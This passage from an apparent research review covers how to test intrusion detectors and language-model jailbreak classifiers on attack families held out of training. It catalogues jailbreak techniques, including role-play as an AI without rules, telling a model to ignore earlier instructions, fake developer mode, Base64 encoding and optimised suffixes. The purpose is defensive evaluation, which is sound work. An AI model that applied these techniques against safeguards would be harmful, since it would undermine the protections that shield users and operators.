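| Port scan | 28.4% | 75.2% | 98.5% |
| Password guessing over SSH | 8.4% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
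| Botnet | 17.8% | 37.2% | 66.9% |
| DoS (Slowhttptest) | 24.0% | 28.1% | 39.0% |

The autoencoder catches the two flooding attacks at any of these thresholds. It catches nearly all port scans only when it also flags about 19,000 of every 100,000 harmless connections, which is more than any security team could investigate.

The pattern was similar on NSL-KDD. At the strictest threshold reported, the autoencoder flagged 96% of the remote-to-local attacks in the official test file, but also 15% of the normal traffic. The neural network that Sapre and colleagues trained on labelled attacks had correctly identified fewer than 1% of the same attacks. Sarhan and colleagues criticise the autoencoder study for not measuring false alarms. This is unfair, because its tables give the accuracy on harmless traffic, but its headline range does leave false alarms out.

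### Holding out one class at a time

Sarhan and colleagues trained detectors on labelled attacks, holding out each of nine attack classes in turn. They used two versions of UNSW-NB15, a simulated dataset from 2015. Both versions describe the same recorded traffic but with different features, and the second uses NetFlow, a common format for summarising connections. The researchers removed addresses, ports and times, which can reveal which connections are attacks.

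Sarhan and colleagues tested two detectors, a neural network and a random forest. Both caught most of the held-out classes, which the researchers found "somewhat surprising". The table shows the average over all nine classes and the results for the three that varied most.

| Class held out | Neural network, original features | Random forest, original features | Neural network, NetFlow | Random forest, NetFlow |
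|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 20% | 15% | 76% | 51% |
| Exploits | 90% | 94% | 81% | 59% |
| Generic | 96% | 59% | over 99% | 99% |
| Average of all nine | 86% | 81% | 92% | 87% |

Fuzzers, which feed a program random input to make it fail, were almost undetectable with the original features and much easier to detect with NetFlow features, while exploits became harder to detect. The attacks were identical in both cases, so how "new" a held-out class is depends partly on the features the detector uses.

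Sarhan and colleagues attribute the weak results to how much the held-out class differs from the training data. For each feature, they calculated the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into another. Most classes had an average distance of about 0.2, but with NetFlow features, the two hardest classes, Fuzzers and Exploits, had averages of 0.9 and 1.0.

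The explanation works less well for the original features. Fuzzers and Exploits both had distances of about 0.5, but the detectors caught at most 20% of one and at least 90% of the other. Generic had the largest distance, 1.0, but the neural network caught 96% of it. Even a very unusual class barely changes the distance if it has few records, because the method compares the training data with test data that contains every class.

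The false-positive rate was not fixed either. When Fuzzers were held out, the random forest using the original features flagged only 0.06% of harmless records, compared with more than 0.3% when any other class was held out. It was flagging records less readily, and might have caught some of the missed Fuzzers at the same false-positive rate as in the other tests.

Results from industrial networks were worse. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three published detectors after removing individual attacks, and then whole categories of attack, from their training data. The detectors were largely unable to detect the removed attacks. When trained on a single attack, they detected others only in special cases. The paper concluded that the detectors behaved much more like signature matching than their designers had promised.

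### Synthetic variants and held-out families compared

Making new attacks from known ones takes less work than retraining a detector for each attack family. Some researchers train a generative model on known attacks and treat its output as zero-day attacks. Others make small changes to the features of known attacks and check whether the detector still flags them. A detector that still flags the altered attacks may miss a new kind of attack.

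Zaro (2026) tested that conclusion directly in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks in place of new ones, and to hold out real attack families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like them. The altered attacks behaved differently, and the paper became about that difference.

Zaro used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and removed 384,774 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates, which left about 1.7 million. The attacks fell into six families. Zaro trained four detectors:

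- a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees;
- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it;
- a 1D-CNN, a small neural network that looks for local patterns in the list of features;
- an FT-Transformer, a small version of the type of neural network used in language models, adapted to tables of data.

Zaro held out each attack family in turn, set the false-positive rate at 1%, and ran every experiment with five random seeds. Each seed gave a different sample of flows and different starting values for the models.

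Zaro altered known attacks by changing only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker can influence, such as the size and timing of the packets the attacker sends. The main comparison allowed changes that would at most roughly double a typical feature. Some methods queried the detector repeatedly to find the change that lowered its score most. The second row of the table gives the detection rate under whichever method worked best for the attacker.

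| Attacks in the test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known families, altered | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Held-out families, average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| DoS held out | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed DoS held out | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan held out | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
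| Password guessing held out | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet held out (221 test flows) | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks held out (32 test flows) | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

Every detector did better on altered attacks than on held-out families, by 24 to 72 percentage points, and the altered attacks were easier in all 20 combinations of detector and seed. An altered attack stays close to the original, whereas a new family may be far from any known attack. The detectors also caught 71% to 95% of blends of two known families, so blends were a poor substitute for new families too.

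Robustness to altered attacks was also a poor guide for choosing a detector. Random forest and XGBoost were equally robust, but random forest caught nearly twice as many attacks from held-out families. The FT-Transformer was more robust than the 1D-CNN but did slightly worse on held-out families. The two tree-based detectors beat the two neural networks on both measures. With only four detectors, however, the correlation between the two rankings (0.60) could easily be due to chance.

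The comparison could have been unfair because many altered flows were internally inconsistent. For example, a flow's rate in bytes per second might not match its total bytes and duration. Zaro repeated the test with these features recalculated, and the gaps hardly changed. Zaro also ran an exact search for changes that would fool the tree-based detectors, which confirmed that they were robust within the permitted limits. The neural networks were robust only to moderate changes. With a higher limit on changes, which Zaro considered unrealistic, the 1D-CNN's detection rate fell to 18.7%.

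Other stand-ins provide even less evidence about new attacks. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99.07% accuracy on "novel" attacks. But its test labels counted any record far enough from the known data as a zero-day attack, so a detector can score well by learning the same distance rule. The score doesn't show whether the distant records were attacks, or whether the detector would catch a new attack that resembled ordinary traffic.

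### What made a held-out family easy or hard

All four detectors caught every flow from distributed DoS attacks, in which many machines flood one target, without having trained on that family. Zaro plausibly attributes this to ordinary DoS attacks, which remained in the training data and have similar traffic volumes. But when DoS was held out and distributed DoS was in the training data, the two neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS flows. This may be because the DoS family is more varied, since it includes several tools that work in different ways.

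Some averages in the table combine very different results from individual runs. The random forest caught 81–85% of port scans with two seeds and 23–26% with the other three, for an average of 48%. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. The attack family, method and settings were the same each time, so chance differences in sampling or starting values determined whether the detector recognised the family. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnets or web attacks individually because those families are so small.

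The failures were not visible in the AUROC figures. For unseen port scans, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught only 10% at the chosen threshold. The port scans generally scored higher than most harmless traffic but not higher than the most suspicious 1% of it. Averaged over all held-out families, the AUROC was 0.963 for the random forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, so anyone relying on AUROC would have judged them about equally good. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in jailbreak detectors.

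Zaro also tested whether detectors designed for unknown attacks would do better. An autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught an average of 4.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. An isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest, had an AUROC of 0.88 and caught 10.5% at the same false-positive rate. Zaro's autoencoder caught 0.6% of distributed DoS flows, while the one built by Hindy and colleagues caught 99.7%. The two studies used different models and different versions of the data, but much of the difference probably comes from the threshold, because Zaro's autoencoder flagged 1% of harmless traffic and Hindy and colleagues' flagged 19%. Ordinary traffic contains many odd but innocent connections, and a detector with a strict threshold catches only the attacks that look stranger than nearly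 all of them.

The other alternative was an open-set detector, which classifies records by known family and flags a record if its confidence that the record is harmless is too low. Using this detector raised XGBoost's average detection rate on held-out families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%. Almost all of XGBoost's gain came from botnets, where detection rose from 21% to 90%. Zaro did not test more sophisticated open-set methods.

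A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, confirmed the overall result but not the results for individual families. Zaro ran three of the detectors on it, with three seeds. Average detection of held-out families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN. Each was again lower than the same detector's rate on altered attacks. But XGBoost, which caught 4% of unseen password guessing in the first dataset, caught all of it in the second, while the 1D-CNN's detection of unseen distributed DoS fell from 100% to 41%. The first dataset therefore doesn't show that password guessing is generally hard to detect when unseen.

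The study has other limits. Both datasets come from the same producer. The neural networks were small, and Zaro did not try training methods that might improve detection of new families. The average gives 32 web attacks the same weight as 5,000 DoS flows. Counting each flow equally raises the random forest's average to 85.1% and XGBoost's to 70.0%, still well below their scores on altered attacks.

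### Different attacks inside one family

Holding out a family assumes that its members have more in common with each other than with the families left in training. *Evaluating the Generalization Gaps of Intrusion Detection Systems Across DoS Attack Variants* (2025) tests this for DoS attacks in CIC-IDS2017. The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on harmless traffic and attacks from one tool, Hulk, which floods a server with web requests. They tested both models on attacks from three other tools. GoldenEye also sends web requests but tries to keep connections open, while Slowloris and Slowhttptest tie up a server by sending requests very slowly.

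Half the records in each test set were harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate. With this split, accuracy A is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless records left unflagged, so the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is 2A − 1. The margins below are this difference.

| Tool in the test | Random forest, accuracy | Margin | Neural network, accuracy | Margin |
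|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye | 76.1% | 52 points | 71.1% | 42 points |
| Slowloris | 60.3% | 21 points | 49.7% | −1 point |
| Slowhttptest | 61.2% | 22 points | 50.3% | 1 point |

The neural network was no better than guessing on the two slow attacks. Even these results overstate its accuracy, because for each test the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test data. With the usual threshold of 0.5, accuracy was sometimes more than ten points lower.

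Some of the failure may come from the dataset. Engelen and colleagues found that Hulk had not worked properly when the traffic was recorded, so the detectors may have learned traffic patterns from a malfunctioning tool. Still, the results fit McHugh's criticism of grouping attacks by the attacker's goal.

### Later traffic

Splitting the data by date seems closer to real use, since a detector always trains on the past, but whether it tests new attacks depends on how the split is made. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) compares three splits of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each with 60% of the data for training. It uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

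Three kinds of model scored a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on an ordinary random split. They did equally well when trained on the earliest 60% of each class and tested on the latest 40%, so the passage of time by itself did little harm, at least over the ten days of recording. But when the researcher split the whole dataset at a single date, macro-F1 fell to about 0.02. Different attacks had run on different days, so this split left seven attack families entirely out of training, and the models detected none of them.

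The fall to 0.02 exaggerates the failure somewhat. The models had to classify attacks by type, and no model can assign a class that was missing from its training data. A model that mistook a new attack for a different type of attack would have raised a useful alarm and still scored zero.

Zaro's data suggest the same conclusion. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the rest, detection of known attacks stayed above 96% for all three detectors. Average detection of held-out families fell modestly, such as from 76.2% to 69.6% for the random forest. The false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to about 1.5% because later harmless traffic differed slightly from the traffic used to set the threshold.

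An earlier study shows how accuracy can mislead in such tests. Freas, Harrison and Long (2019), in *High Performance Attack Estimation in Large-Scale Network Flows*, trained a decision tree on some days of CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on others. Its accuracy was about 98% in cross-validation, but only 69% when it was trained on Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday. Monday had no attacks, so a tree trained on Monday alone could only label traffic harmless. It still scored 99.5% on Thursday, because almost all of that day's traffic was harmless. A tree trained on the other four days, some of which had attacks, scored lower on Thursday, at 92.3%.

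### Another network's dataset

Moving a detector to a different network changes the harmless traffic as well. In *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on only the harmless traffic in CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then did the reverse. The move should have been easy because the same institute helped to make both datasets and used the same software to imitate users, although the 2018 network had 500 machines in the cloud and the 2017 network had only 14.

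Detectors tested on the dataset they were trained on had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.98. When they were tested on the other dataset, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.77, and the autoencoder trained on the first dataset dropped from 0.98 to 0.64. The detectors had learned what was normal on one network, which was a poor guide to what was normal on the other. The mix of attacks also differed, which may account for some of the fall. A badly placed threshold can't explain it, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

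In other cases the threshold is the main problem. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* describes a random forest trained to recognise distributed DoS attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on two days of such attacks from another dataset. The model labelled almost everything harmless on both days. Adjusting its probabilities with labelled traffic from the start of each day largely repaired the detector on one day, because it had already been ranking attacks above harmless traffic but the threshold was in the wrong place. On the other day the ranking itself was poor, so the adjustment helped little.

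Testing a detector on another network is more realistic than holding out an attack family, because detectors are often sold to customers whose networks their makers have never seen. But it is less informative about new attacks. If the detector does worse, the cause may be different attacks, different harmless traffic or both. A held-out family test keeps the network the same, so the missing family is the main change.

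### Replies to Sommer and Paxson

One reply is that the technology has improved. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) argues that newer methods, built specifically to recognise inputs unlike the training data, may help to detect zero-day attacks. It also cites the commercial use of machine learning to find defects in factories, where mistakes are also expensive. The hope is reasonable, but factory products are much more uniform than network traffic, so an unusual part is more likely to be faulty than unusual traffic is to be an attack.

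*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests CLAD, a contrastive method that trains a model to represent records of the same kind as close together and records of different kinds as far apart. On attack classes held out of training, ordinary supervised classifiers got much worse, and CLAD significantly outperformed both them and anomaly detectors. The two measures were AUROC and the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the held-out class. No operator could set that threshold in advance, so the results show that CLAD separates unseen attacks from harmless traffic better than the other methods do, but not how many attacks it would catch at a threshold chosen beforehand.

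The experiments with held-out classes also suggest that Sommer and Paxson were somewhat too pessimistic. Sarhan and colleagues' detectors caught more than 80% of held-out attacks on average, and Zaro's random forest caught 76% at a 1% false-positive rate. These results may still fit Sommer and Paxson's argument if the held-out attacks resembled something in training. But similarity is hard to define before the test. XGBoost classified unseen password guessing as harmless in one dataset and as an attack in the other, which no one could have predicted from the family's name.

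Sommer and Paxson's practical advice has held up better than their general doubts. Lecture slides from Stanford University list their main recommendations, which include narrowing what the detector is meant to find, working out what it can and can't detect, and preferring classification to outlier detection. Zaro's results support the last recommendation. At the same false alarm rate, the random forest trained on other attacks caught about seven times as many attacks from unseen families as the isolation forest trained on no attacks.

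## Choosing what to hold out

AI misuse has no agreed list of attack families, whereas intrusion-detection researchers could take theirs from the labels in a shared dataset. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, sorts jailbreaks into three categories. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses six, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) uses seven. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) divides them into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms.

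Instead of holding out an attack technique, an evaluator can hold out a harmful topic, a source dataset, the output of one attack tool, or everything written by one person or group. Each choice tests a different claim and leaves different similarities between the training and test data.

| Unit held out | Claim tested: the classifier catches... | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
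| Attack technique | a disguise it has not seen | the requests, their topics and the source's formatting |
| Harmful topic | a kind of harm it has not seen | the techniques and templates |
| Source dataset | attacks that someone else collected | techniques, and sometimes the original source |
| Generating tool | the output of a program it has not seen | the method, if a similar tool stays in training |
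| Person or campaign | an attacker it has not seen | popular techniques and the model under attack |

### What each unit leaves in common

A prompt's jailbreak technique is separate from its topic. Maple and colleagues start from 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and rewrite them using various jailbreak techniques. With data like this, an evaluator can hold out either techniques or topics, but the training and test sets will still share the other. For example, a classifier trained without role-play prompts may still have been trained on the same requests rewritten with other techniques.

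A single prompt can appear in many training records. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) produced 563,216 training records from 9,968 prompts by running them on up to 16 models and with several attack techniques. The researchers kept all records of a question on the same side of the split, since a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise the question.

One of the twelve jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had the opposite problem. All its prompts contained the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end, so a detector could catch the whole family just by recognising that request. The researchers therefore built a second version with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the added strings.

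Holding out a topic is useful if a developer wants to know how a classifier would handle a harm its policy doesn't yet cover. It is less relevant to new jailbreaks, because developers choose which topics to prohibit and can collect examples of each.

Holding out a dataset, like moving an intrusion detector to another network, changes several things at once: the techniques, the writers and the formatting. Datasets with different names can also share a source. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a test set of 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts as distinct from the training data, but the training jailbreaks came from the same collection as the test prompts. An evaluator holding out a dataset has to trace its records to their original sources.

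Tools are convenient units to hold out because the evaluator knows which tool made each prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* used families defined by tool, such as the output of PLeak and PromptFuzz. The weakness is that tools often borrow from each other.

Holding out all attacks by one person or campaign (a coordinated effort by one group) would come closest to the operator's problem, since new attackers won't be in the training data. It requires records of who wrote what, which most public datasets lack. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students write 1,364 attack conversations, an average of 28 each, so a random split would put most students' work in both the training and test sets. Even if all of a student's conversations were held out, the two sets would still have a lot in common, because 36 of the 48 students used the same technique, presenting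 the request as harmless research or something similar.

### One taxonomy and its blurred edges

The students in that study attacked an Italian language model, Minerva-7B, in two-hour sessions. Giarrusso and colleagues then labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand. Their seven families describe how an attack gets around a model's safeguards.

| Family | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
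| Impersonation and fiction | asking the model to play an AI without rules | 696 |
| Goal conflict | telling the model to ignore earlier instructions | 624 |
| Cognitive overload | splitting a request into fragments | 289 |
| Persuasion | claiming that the matter is urgent | 250 |
| Data poisoning | escalating slowly over several turns | 198 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | writing the request in Base64, a text code | 139 |
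| Privilege escalation | claiming that the model is in developer mode | 100 |

"Data poisoning" here means corrupting the conversation, whereas elsewhere it usually means corrupting a model's training data.

The counts total 2,296, far more than the number of conversations, because most conversations mix several techniques. "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, for example, combine fiction with goal conflict. Hiding instructions in a code comment or a file often combines obfuscation with cognitive overload. Attack strings found by a program didn't fit any of the seven families, so the researchers counted them separately.

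Chu and colleagues avoid some of these overlaps by classifying attacks by how they are made, but this separates attacks that look alike. Three of their six classes contain tools that add a suffix to the request. LAA finds the suffix by random search, GCG finds it using the model's gradients, and AdvPrompter generates it with a language model trained for the task. An evaluator who held out LAA's class would leave the other two tools' suffixes in the training data.

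There are two common ways to classify mixed attacks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts them in a separate class, and Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. Both rules give clear labels, but either can leave examples of a held-out mechanism in the training data. If DAN prompts are labeled as fiction, they stay in training when the evaluator holds out goal conflict, so the classifier still learns from examples of goal conflict.

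A safer rule is to remove every record that uses the held-out technique at all, and to report results separately for pure and mixed attacks. This can remove a large share of the data. For impersonation and fiction, it would remove 51% of the conversations.

Evaluators also can't yet rely on a general-purpose model to do the labelling. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques used in successful attacks. It identified 22% of the correct families on average, and 26% when given the taxonomy. Newer models may do better, but every missed label can leave an attack from the held-out family in the training data.

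### What happened when Fomin held out whole datasets

The 18 public datasets that Fomin used contain about 105,000 records, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless records include office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots. Fomin treated two datasets as one because they had the same instructions and goal, which left 17 to hold out in turn.

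The main probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC fell on Llama-3.1-8B and on three other models.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

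(The rounded scores for the last model imply 16.9 points.) Six of the datasets came with official test files, which were no harder than cross-validation (AUROC 0.997 on Llama). The records in these files came from the same sources as the training data. On one of the six, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test file and 69.1% when Fomin held the dataset out of training. On another, the difference was only 1.2 points.

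A likely reason is that a classifier can score well by recognising where a record came from. In 11 of the 17 datasets every record has the same label, so a classifier that can tell office emails from a jailbreak collection can label both correctly. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a record's source. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probe uses, and 96.6% using features extracted from the activations by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as many separate signals. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

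The accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless records, so datasets with only one label don't explain the whole gap.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. They included:

- training the classifier while penalising it for information that reveals the source;
- giving small datasets more weight;
- balancing attacks and harmless records within each dataset;
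- deleting the parts of the activations that best identify the source.

Changes in held-out accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Deleting the parts that identify the source caused the largest loss, while deleting randomly chosen parts of the same size made almost no difference. Some of the information that reveals a record's source therefore also seems to help in recognising attacks.

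Fomin does not claim to have proved that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 suspicious features barely changed the AUROC, apparently because other features made up for them. Part of the gap may also come from how the score is calculated, because the held-out AUROC pools scores from 17 probes, each with its own scale. Cross-validation has less of this problem because its five probes are trained on nearly the same data.

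The averages also hide large differences between models. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the results of an AI agent's tools, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Dataset or category?

Fomin also held out whole categories of attack, each made up of several datasets. The table compares the two tests on Llama.

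| Records tested | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless records | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The category of plain harmful requests consists of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, which produce similar activations. When Fomin held out one, the other stayed in training. Holding out both lowered the score by 26.5 points, so holding out only one had made the test much too easy for these requests. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the remaining datasets in the category had hardly helped, so removing them made little difference.

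The average for plain harmful requests also combines very different results. In the held-out dataset test, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Both contain direct requests for harmful help, though some of HarmBench's come with a passage of context. Having the probe read the last token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench to 65.0%, but cut it from 71.4% to 29.1% on a dataset of attacks hidden in emails.

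Fomin takes differences like these as a reason to hold out individual datasets rather than whole categories. They are a good reason to report each dataset separately, but the fall to 44.6% shows that when a dataset is held out, the datasets most closely related to it sometimes need to be held out too. It makes sense to run both tests where there is enough data.

### How a technique split can leak the source

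Holding out a technique can also give misleading results when the classifier can easily tell which source a record came from. Suppose that role-play attacks and fake research requests both come from one jailbreak collection, and the harmless records are office emails. The evaluator removes all the role-play attacks from training but keeps the fake research requests. From these, the classifier can learn to flag anything formatted like the collection. It then flags the role-play attacks because of their formatting, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that it can detect a new technique.

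Fomin points out this weakness in the evaluation of an earlier probe, TaskTracker, whose developers held out types of attack but trained and tested on the same datasets. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) may have had the same problem in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to detect jailbreaks, held out five types in turn, and got almost perfect results.

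| Type held out | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Superior model | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

The AUROC was at least 0.99 for every type. On random splits the detection rate was 98.3%, so holding out a type made little difference. Hawkins and colleagues note that three of the types (superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking) belong to one larger group, so holding out one still left similar types in the training data. They also note that ethical appeal, the most distinctive type, had the lowest detection rate.

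But 1,405 of their 1,483 original jailbreaks came from a single collection. Most of the harmless prompts came from it too, so recognising the collection would not have been enough to find the attacks. The jailbreaks in it could still share copied wording or other habits unrelated to technique. Many of the type labels were also assigned by a classifier that was just over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the held-out type probably stayed in training.

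One solution is to hold out a technique and a source together. For example, a dataset might have three techniques and three sources, with 100 attacks for each of the nine combinations. To test role-play from source A, the evaluator trains a classifier only on the 400 attacks that are neither role-play nor from source A, and tests it on the 100 that are both. A second classifier trains on 400 attacks that use the other two techniques, drawn from all three sources, and takes the same test. If the second does much better, training on source A helped it. The harmless records need to be split by source in the same way, or the classifier may learn which sources are harmless. The drawback is that the first classifier can't use the other 400 attacks at all.

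### Transfer between 35 attack methods

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 requests, which largely avoided differences in the requests between methods. Including the unaltered requests, this gave 10,800 prompts. They ran the prompts on five open models and trained probes to predict which prompts would succeed in getting harmful help.

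When the training data included every method, the probes were right 70–89% of the time, depending on the model and the type of probe. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and held out each in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out methods ranged from 41% to 79%, and for some methods it fell below random guessing. The probes on Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, averaged 74–79%. On the other four models, no type of probe averaged more than 64%.

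The probes were trained and tested on the same requests, so they failed on topics that were already in their training data. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit different features of a prompt, though they allow that their probes may have missed a common feature. Differences in success rates may also explain part of the failure, because a probe trained on methods that often work may predict too many successes for one that rarely works.

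This is only indirect evidence about misuse classifiers, because predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is a different task from recognising one. A prompt that asks for malware in Base64 is an attack even if the model can't decode it. The features that make a jailbreak work could vary from method to method while every method remains easy to recognise as an attack. The study does show that a probe can do well on 35 known methods yet learn little that applies to a new one.

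### Merging families that are too alike

If two families are nearly the same, holding out only one leaves very similar attacks in the training data, as happened with denial of service and distributed denial of service in intrusion detection. The evaluator should merge such families and hold them out together. To find them, the evaluator can measure how well a classifier trained on one family detects another, since names and taxonomies are a poor guide.

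High detection alone is not a good reason to merge. A classifier that had learned to recognise harmful intent in general would detect every family after training on any of them, and merging them all would leave nothing to test. Some families are also easy to detect whatever the training data. The comparison therefore has to be with unrelated families:

1. Before any testing, list which pairs of families are clearly unrelated, meaning that they have different techniques, tools and sources.
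2. Train one classifier on each family, using the same number of attacks and the same harmless records each time. Set each threshold to give the same false-positive rate.
3. Measure D(i→j), the detection rate on family j after training on family i alone. Repeat with several random seeds and take the average.
4. For each pair, calculate the excess E(i→j) = D(i→j) − U(j), where U(j) is the median detection rate on j after training on families unrelated to it.
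5. Merge i and j if the excess in either direction is above a margin chosen in advance, such as 20 percentage points.

Leakage in one direction is enough to merge two families. If training on i leaks information about j, then i can't stay in training when the evaluator holds out j, even if training on j leaks nothing about i. The margin is a matter of judgement, so it helps to report held-out results with and without merging. It also helps to use one reference classifier throughout, because otherwise each classifier under test could end up with different families and their scores wouldn't be comparable.

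PAIR and TAP are closely related tools. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, a second scores the target's answer, and the first uses the score to improve the prompt. Chu and colleagues describe TAP as using the same mechanism, plus a model that discards unpromising attempts early. The detection rates below are invented, with GCG's suffixes as one unrelated family and requests translated into Zulu as the other.

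| Trained on | Tested on PAIR | Tested on TAP |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | – | 91% |
| TAP | 94% | – |
| GCG | 22% | 25% |
| Zulu | 14% | 17% |

The median of the two unrelated families is 18% for PAIR and 21% for TAP. The excess is therefore 94 − 18 = 76 points for PAIR and 91 − 21 = 70 points for TAP, so the evaluator merges the tools. If training on TAP had caught only 25% of PAIR's attacks, and training on PAIR had caught a similar share of TAP's, the tools would have stayed separate despite their common design. A real test would need more than two unrelated families.

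The evaluator should also check why the excess is so high. If both tools used the same language model to write their prompts, the classifier may have learned that model's style. If both started from the same requests, it may have learned the requests. Rerunning one tool with a different language model, and then with different requests, would distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the families are too alike to hold out separately as they are, but new data might make them usable.

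Some attacks are related in less obvious ways than PAIR and TAP. AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks from handwritten prompts through repeated small changes, so its output may resemble handwritten attacks, which Chu and colleagues put in a different class. They had no source code for another tool, MasterKey, so they used its published template to rewrite a popular handwritten prompt. Holding out MasterKey alone would therefore leave the original prompt in the training data.

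Merging can shrink a list of families considerably. The twelve that Tehabsim and colleagues used include PAIR and TAP, three sets of persuasive rewrites, each generated by a different model, and two kinds of optimised suffix. Including such similar families did no harm in their study, which removed none from training. But if the procedure merged each of these groups, an evaluator running a held-out family test on the same data would have only eight families.

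## Building the split without leaks

Choosing families settles what to leave out of training, but individual records can still connect the two sides. A held-out role-play prompt may have a near-duplicate that someone labelled as a different technique, or it may contain a request that also appears in the training data. The evaluator can find most of these links before training anything, by taking attacks and harmless records through the same six steps:

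1. Record where each item came from.
2. Remove exact copies.
3. Find near-duplicates among the records that remain.
4. Join linked records into groups.
5. Put each group entirely on one side of the split.
6. Check the result by finding the closest training record to each test record.

### Origins and exact copies

A record's origin includes its source dataset, the person or tool that wrote it, the template, the underlying request and, for a prompt injection, the surrounding document. Recording the origin is the first step, because later it can only be guessed from the text. Many datasets no longer have this information. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines 128 public time-series datasets and finds that 41 have test sets that are not independent of the training data, and that 65 lack the records needed to check whether the training and test sets share sources.

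To find exact copies, a program runs each text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, so the program can sort the codes instead of comparing every pair of texts. A single extra space changes the code, so the evaluator first normalises the texts, for example by converting them to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces and deleting invisible characters.

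The normalised version is only for comparison. To find duplicates in *PhreshPhish*, a dataset of phishing websites, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) lower-case web addresses but keep the originals in the data. Keeping the original matters even more for jailbreaks, because odd spacing may be the whole attack, and lower-casing Base64 text makes it impossible to decode. Where a program can decode a prompt, it should compare the decoded text as well. If two copies have different labels, someone has to read them and decide which label is right.

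### Near-duplicates

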